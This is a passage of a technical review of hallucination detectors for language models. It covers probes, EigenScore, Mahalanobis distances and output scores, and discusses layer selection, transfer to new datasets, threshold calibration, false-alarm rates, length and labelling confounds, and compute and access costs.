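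3. Retrain the probe at that layer on all four parts, and test it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts as the test set, and average the five results.

The chosen layer may differ from round to round, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. Someone applying the procedure to a new task needs that estimate. Any other choice guided by results, such as the token position, pooling type or value of $w$ in the peak rule, should also be made in the second step. Different answers to the same question should stay in the same part, or the probe could learn about the test questions during training.

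### Does the best layer for the last token suit an average?

Most of this evidence concerns single tokens. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, HalluTracer, the layer-selection study, and Yin and colleagues all use only one token position, so their preferred layers may not be best for mean-pooled embeddings.

There is good reason to expect the most useful layers to differ between last-token and averaged embeddings. If every question ends with a question mark, the last token starts out the same, like BERT's CLS token, so its early hidden states contain little about the question. An average includes the other tokens from the first layer, so its useful layers could begin earlier. The intrinsic dimension of averages may also peak at a different layer, so FEPoID would need to be tested separately on averages before being relied on.

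Few studies directly compare single-token embeddings with pooled ones. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that the question's last token gave an AUROC 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than averaging or max pooling did. They compared these methods only at that layer, and averaging might have done better at another. *Grounding Probes* averages the response tokens, but it also uses a single layer. A fair comparison would use validation data to choose the best layer separately for each kind of embedding.

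## Do these detectors still work on new data?

Nested cross-validation guards against the inflated scores that come from choosing a layer on the test data, but it still trains and tests on answers from the same dataset. After deployment, the questions, the prompts and sometimes the model change. Probes usually keep much of their accuracy when the new data resembles the training data, but often fall to near chance when the task changes.

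### From one dataset to another

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* trained detectors on two of three datasets and tested them on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.549 on TriviaQA, 0.512 on MedQA and 0.568 on GSM8K. Adding the method's trained input vectors raised the TriviaQA result to 0.625 but lowered the GSM8K result to 0.516. Linear probes for Qwen3 8B scored between 0.70 and 0.78 when trained and tested on the same dataset. The exact drop is unknown because the models differ, but the detectors seem to lose most of their predictive power on new datasets.

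Detectors lose less performance when the new data is similar to their training data. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench, another set of mathematics problems, as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on TriviaQA scored 5 to 16 points lower on two other question-answering datasets than probes trained on those datasets.

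However, a detector can do worse on a new dataset even when the task is the same. The probes in *Grounding Probes*, trained on RAGTruth, had AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogues, which may explain the lower AUROCs on dialogues. It does contain summaries, but the probes still scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's.

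Some detectors transfer to new datasets better than others. *TriLens* (2026) compares three detectors on four datasets, training each detector on one dataset at a time and testing it on all four. SAPLMA's mean AUROC fell from 0.778 on the training dataset to 0.678 on the others. A detector from *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how hidden states change between layers, fell from 0.825 to 0.738. The method *TriLens* proposes, which measures the entropy of the next-token predictions implied by each layer, fell only from 0.907 to 0.848.

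*PARALLAX* reports much worse results. Its probe uses differences between the mean-pooled embeddings of four layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows AUROC for every combination of training and test dataset, with results on the training dataset in bold.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.640** | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
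| MedHallu | 0.489 | **0.401** | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | **0.595** | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | **0.478** | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | **0.437** | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | **0.804** |

The 30 AUROCs on new datasets average 0.504, and only two exceed 0.60. Three probes score below 0.35 on HaluBench, so they usually rank correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

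The paper says that probes transfer well between datasets of the same kind, and cites the 0.725 from HaluEval to HaluBench. But it classifies these two datasets as different kinds, since HaluEval supplies ready-made answers and HaluBench contains freely generated ones. RAGTruth also contains freely generated answers, yet transfer between it and HaluBench gives only 0.307 and 0.522.

The table probably exaggerates how much the probe's performance drops on a new dataset, because the probe was already weak on its training data. It scores 0.640 on HaluEval in the table but 0.96 in the paper's main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Still, the general pattern matches Orgad and colleagues' finding that few probes beat a simple output score on an unfamiliar task.

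### New prompts and new models

Changing the prompt seems to do less damage than changing the task. In *HACK* (2025), the performance of linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B differed by less than 5% when they were moved between prompt settings on TriviaQA. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 ways of estimating whether an answer is wrong. Typing errors and earlier chat messages had little effect on most of them, but an added instruction to answer confidently did more harm, especially to scores based on GPT-4o-mini's output probabilities.

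A probe's weights can't simply be copied to another model, because features with the same number don't represent the same thing in both models. However, a detector can run its own model on text that another model wrote. In the TriviaQA experiments for *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but for any given set of answers, the detector built on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, was usually the best. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* also found that probes on larger models did better, regardless of which of five models had written the text.

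Not every detector still works on new data. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) tests detectors that look for errors in individual reasoning steps. On models other than the one it was trained on, its student detector had AUROCs between 0.334 and 0.585, while its teacher detector stayed between 0.901 and 0.917.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

AUROC measures only ranking, but a working detector also needs a threshold. Suppose a new prompt format moves every embedding by the same vector $c$. A linear probe's score then becomes

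$$w^{\top}(\bar{h}+c) = w^{\top}\bar{h} + w^{\top}c,$$

so every score moves by the same amount. If correct answers used to score about 0 and wrong ones about 2, a threshold of 1 separated them. Adding 3 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but now every answer sets off an alarm. A new threshold of 4 fixes the problem. No threshold helps if the difference between correct and wrong answers now points in a direction that the probe ignores.

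Distance scores are especially prone to this problem. A new subject can increase the distance of both correct and wrong answers, which helps detect unfamiliar text but causes false alarms when the goal is to detect errors.

To measure threshold error, Bakman and colleagues used 500 calibration examples to choose thresholds meant to catch a given share of wrong answers. They then compared that target with the share caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table shows the average gap for Llama 3 8B over all targets from 0 to 1.

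| Score | Calibrated on TriviaQA | On Natural Questions | On GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

With thresholds calibrated on GSM8K, EigenScore misses its target by almost 30 percentage points on average. EigenScore has no training stage and each column uses the same test dataset, so the calibration data doesn't affect its ranking. The increase in the average miss from 0.040 to 0.295 comes entirely from the threshold.

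Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme example of a misplaced threshold in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. The difference between its logits for YES and NO still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A single threshold on this difference, fitted on problems with other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Because this score comes from the model's output, the result doesn't show how often hidden-state detectors have the same problem.

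Re-estimating a threshold takes far fewer labels than training a new probe, but it can't fix a reversed ranking. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 in one arrangement. Well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a good ranking either. In *HalluScan* (2026), the method whose predicted probabilities best matched the real frequency of hallucinations had an AUROC of only 0.527.

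### How often is an alarm right?

Even if a detector's ranking and threshold both transfer to new data, most of its alarms can be false when errors are rare. Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers, 5% of which are wrong, and a detector flags 95% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. It flags 95 wrong answers and 380 correct ones, so 80% of its alarms are false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
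|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 380 | 1,520 | 1,900 |
| Total | 475 | 1,525 | 2,000 |

Only 95 of the 475 alarms are true, or one in five. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is wrong, the detector catches a share $r$ of them and its false alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If half the answers were wrong, as in many test sets, 83% of alarms would be correct. If 5% were wrong, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 5% for half the alarms to be correct.

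The detector could still be useful as a first filter. Only 5 of the 1,525 answers it passes are wrong, so a slower check of the other 475 would catch most errors. How useful this is depends on the base rate of hallucinations, which varies widely. In the test data for *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), about 6% of the tokens from Mistral 7B are labeled as hallucinated, compared with 59% of those from the much smaller TinyLlama on a different dataset.

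### Answer length and faulty labels

A detector may also fail on new data because it learned something other than correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) tested the simplest alternative, answer length, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question-answering datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The table shows mean AUROC when the prompt included five example questions.

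| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |

With Mistral, EigenScore barely beats counting the tokens in one answer. Its correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The study didn't test probes or Mahalanobis distances, but length is easy to recover from averaged embeddings in at least one encoder, so those detectors need the same check.

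Labels can make the length problem much worse. Many studies label an answer by its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. The score combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence makes up. Janiak and colleagues followed earlier work in counting any answer that scored below 0.3 as wrong.

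In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model's answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", has 12 words, one of which matches the reference. Its score is $2/(12+1)$, or about 0.15, so the rule marks it wrong. In another example, the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so the rule marks it correct.

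On one dataset, NQ-Open, this rule marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct when the prompt had no examples, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% as correct. If GPT-4o-mini's labels were right, at least a third of the answers that the rule marked wrong were correct.

Random labelling errors would make a good detector look worse. Let $A$ be its true AUROC, $a$ the share of "wrong" labels on correct answers, and $b$ the share of "correct" labels on wrong answers. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's score, the measured AUROC is

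$$0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - a - b).$$

With $A = 0.8$, $a = 1/3$ and $b = 0$, a test would report 0.70.

But both ROUGE's errors and many detectors' scores are related to answer length. When GPT-4o-mini's labels replaced ROUGE's on the same NQ-Open answers, the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.934 to 0.634, EigenScore's from 0.873 to 0.669, and perplexity's from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports perplexity's drop as 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower score. Dividing by the higher score gives 31%.

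Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that any bias shared by the labels and the detector distorts AUROC in this way. They compared seven labelling methods with human ratings of 450 answers, and the methods that use a language model as judge agreed best with the human ratings. With labels from those methods, length ranked last among the scores they tested, which conflicts with Janiak and colleagues' results.

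Refusals may explain part of the conflict. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, and Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in the test with examples. A refusal is often longer than a one-word answer, so length could detect refusals without detecting false claims.

A language model's labels need checking too. Janiak and colleagues selected 200 answers to include many on which the two methods disagreed. People judged about a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini called hallucinations to be correct. The error rate should be lower on ordinary answers, since this sample was chosen to be difficult.

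### Style, topic and difficulty

Other visible features can be as informative as length. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments, then predicted whether the conclusions were correct from ten features of the text, such as length and whether the sentence was complete. For a 4-billion-parameter model, these features achieved AUROCs of 0.947 under strict labels and 0.970 under lenient ones, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for hidden-state probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could recognize from the text alone.

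Their task of judging ready-made conclusions allows a stricter test, because some false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles exchanged. A probe separated these pairs with an AUROC of 0.915, which fell to 0.592 when the researchers removed the premises. The probe must therefore have used the relation between premises and conclusion in these cases. For conclusions made false by negation, it scored 0.933 without the premises, so it could detect them from their wording alone.

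A detector can get a high AUROC from question difficulty alone, without using any information about the answer. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A detector gives every answer to the hard question a score of 1 and every answer to the easy question a 0. Counting ties as half, its AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90. For either question alone, all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5.

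The following controls would expose each shortcut.

| Possible shortcut | Control |
|---|---|
| Length | Report the AUROC of length alone, and compare correct and wrong answers of equal length |
| Topic | Keep whole topics out of the training data and test on those |
| Style | Have the same model write all the answers under the same prompt, or use pairs with the same words |
| Difficulty | Sample several answers to each question and compare only answers to the same question |
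| Labelling rule | Have people check a random sample, and repeat the test with another rule |

Comparing answers to the same question leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, so those errors need a separate test.

### Detectors under one protocol

*PARALLAX* compares 22 methods on six datasets, though it also introduces the layer-difference probe. The table shows AUROC for some of the methods on Llama 3.3 70B.

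| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, last token at one layer | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Probe on averaged tokens from several layers | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Probe on differences between those layers | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average log-probability | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

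Trained probes clearly do best on HaluBench, and mean pooling works about as well as using the last token. Across twelve models, the mean-pooled probe has a mean AUROC of 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.883 on HaluBench, compared with 0.706 and 0.879 for SAPLMA, which uses the last token. Taking differences between layers doesn't help (0.669 and 0.879).

The scores on ready-made answers need caution, because the layer-difference probe's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the researchers repeated the test with freely generated answers. They also report that a text-similarity score reaches 0.98 on HaluEval, but its formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. The 0.98 is therefore not a fair measure of how much the wording alone reveals.

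*PARALLAX*'s conclusion that no method works on RAGTruth is too strong. It reports AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method, but its own table lists 0.78 for a probe that measures how hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. The results in *Grounding Probes* also imply an AUROC of at least 0.74 on RAGTruth's summaries. *PARALLAX* trained a probe with 49,164 features on only 400 RAGTruth examples, so that probe may have failed there because it had too little data.

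None of the 22 methods is a Mahalanobis distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues do compare distances, probes and output probabilities in their benchmark, but they were testing their own method. Vazhentsev also helped to develop LM-Polygraph, a software library for comparing uncertainty scores. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in the 2023 paper on the library, so even a shared protocol can bias results towards one kind of detector.

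### Access, cost and the models tested

| Detector | Access needed | Data needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Token probabilities | None | Almost none |
| Comparing the text of sampled answers | Text | None | Several more answers |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | None | Several more answers |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states | Reference texts, from correct answers if the aim is to find errors | One calculation per embedding or token |
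| Probe | Hidden states | Labelled answers | One small calculation |
| Probe on a separate model | Text | Labelled answers | One pass through the second model |

All of these detectors need some data to set a threshold. A Mahalanobis detector must also store a covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a model with 4,096 features. Training time varies more. A linear probe can be trained on saved hidden states, while the method in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* took about 27 hours to train for Qwen3 32B on GSM8K.

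For closed models, the harder limit is access to the hidden states these detectors use. Bakman and colleagues report no SAPLMA or EigenScore results for GPT-4o-mini because outsiders can't access its hidden states. A developer could run these detectors on its own models, and anyone else could use a probe on a separate open model.

*PARALLAX* uses twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Janiak and colleagues use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Villuri and colleagues use models with at most 8 billion. None of these studies uses hidden states from a current frontier model.

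Evidence on reasoning also comes only from open models. *PARALLAX* tested the averaged probe on two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On HaluBench, the probe scored 0.788 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.873 for the 70-billion-parameter model. HaluBench tests question answering, so these scores don't measure how well a detector finds an error partway through a long chain of reasoning. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* tests individual steps, but its student detector failed when the model changed.
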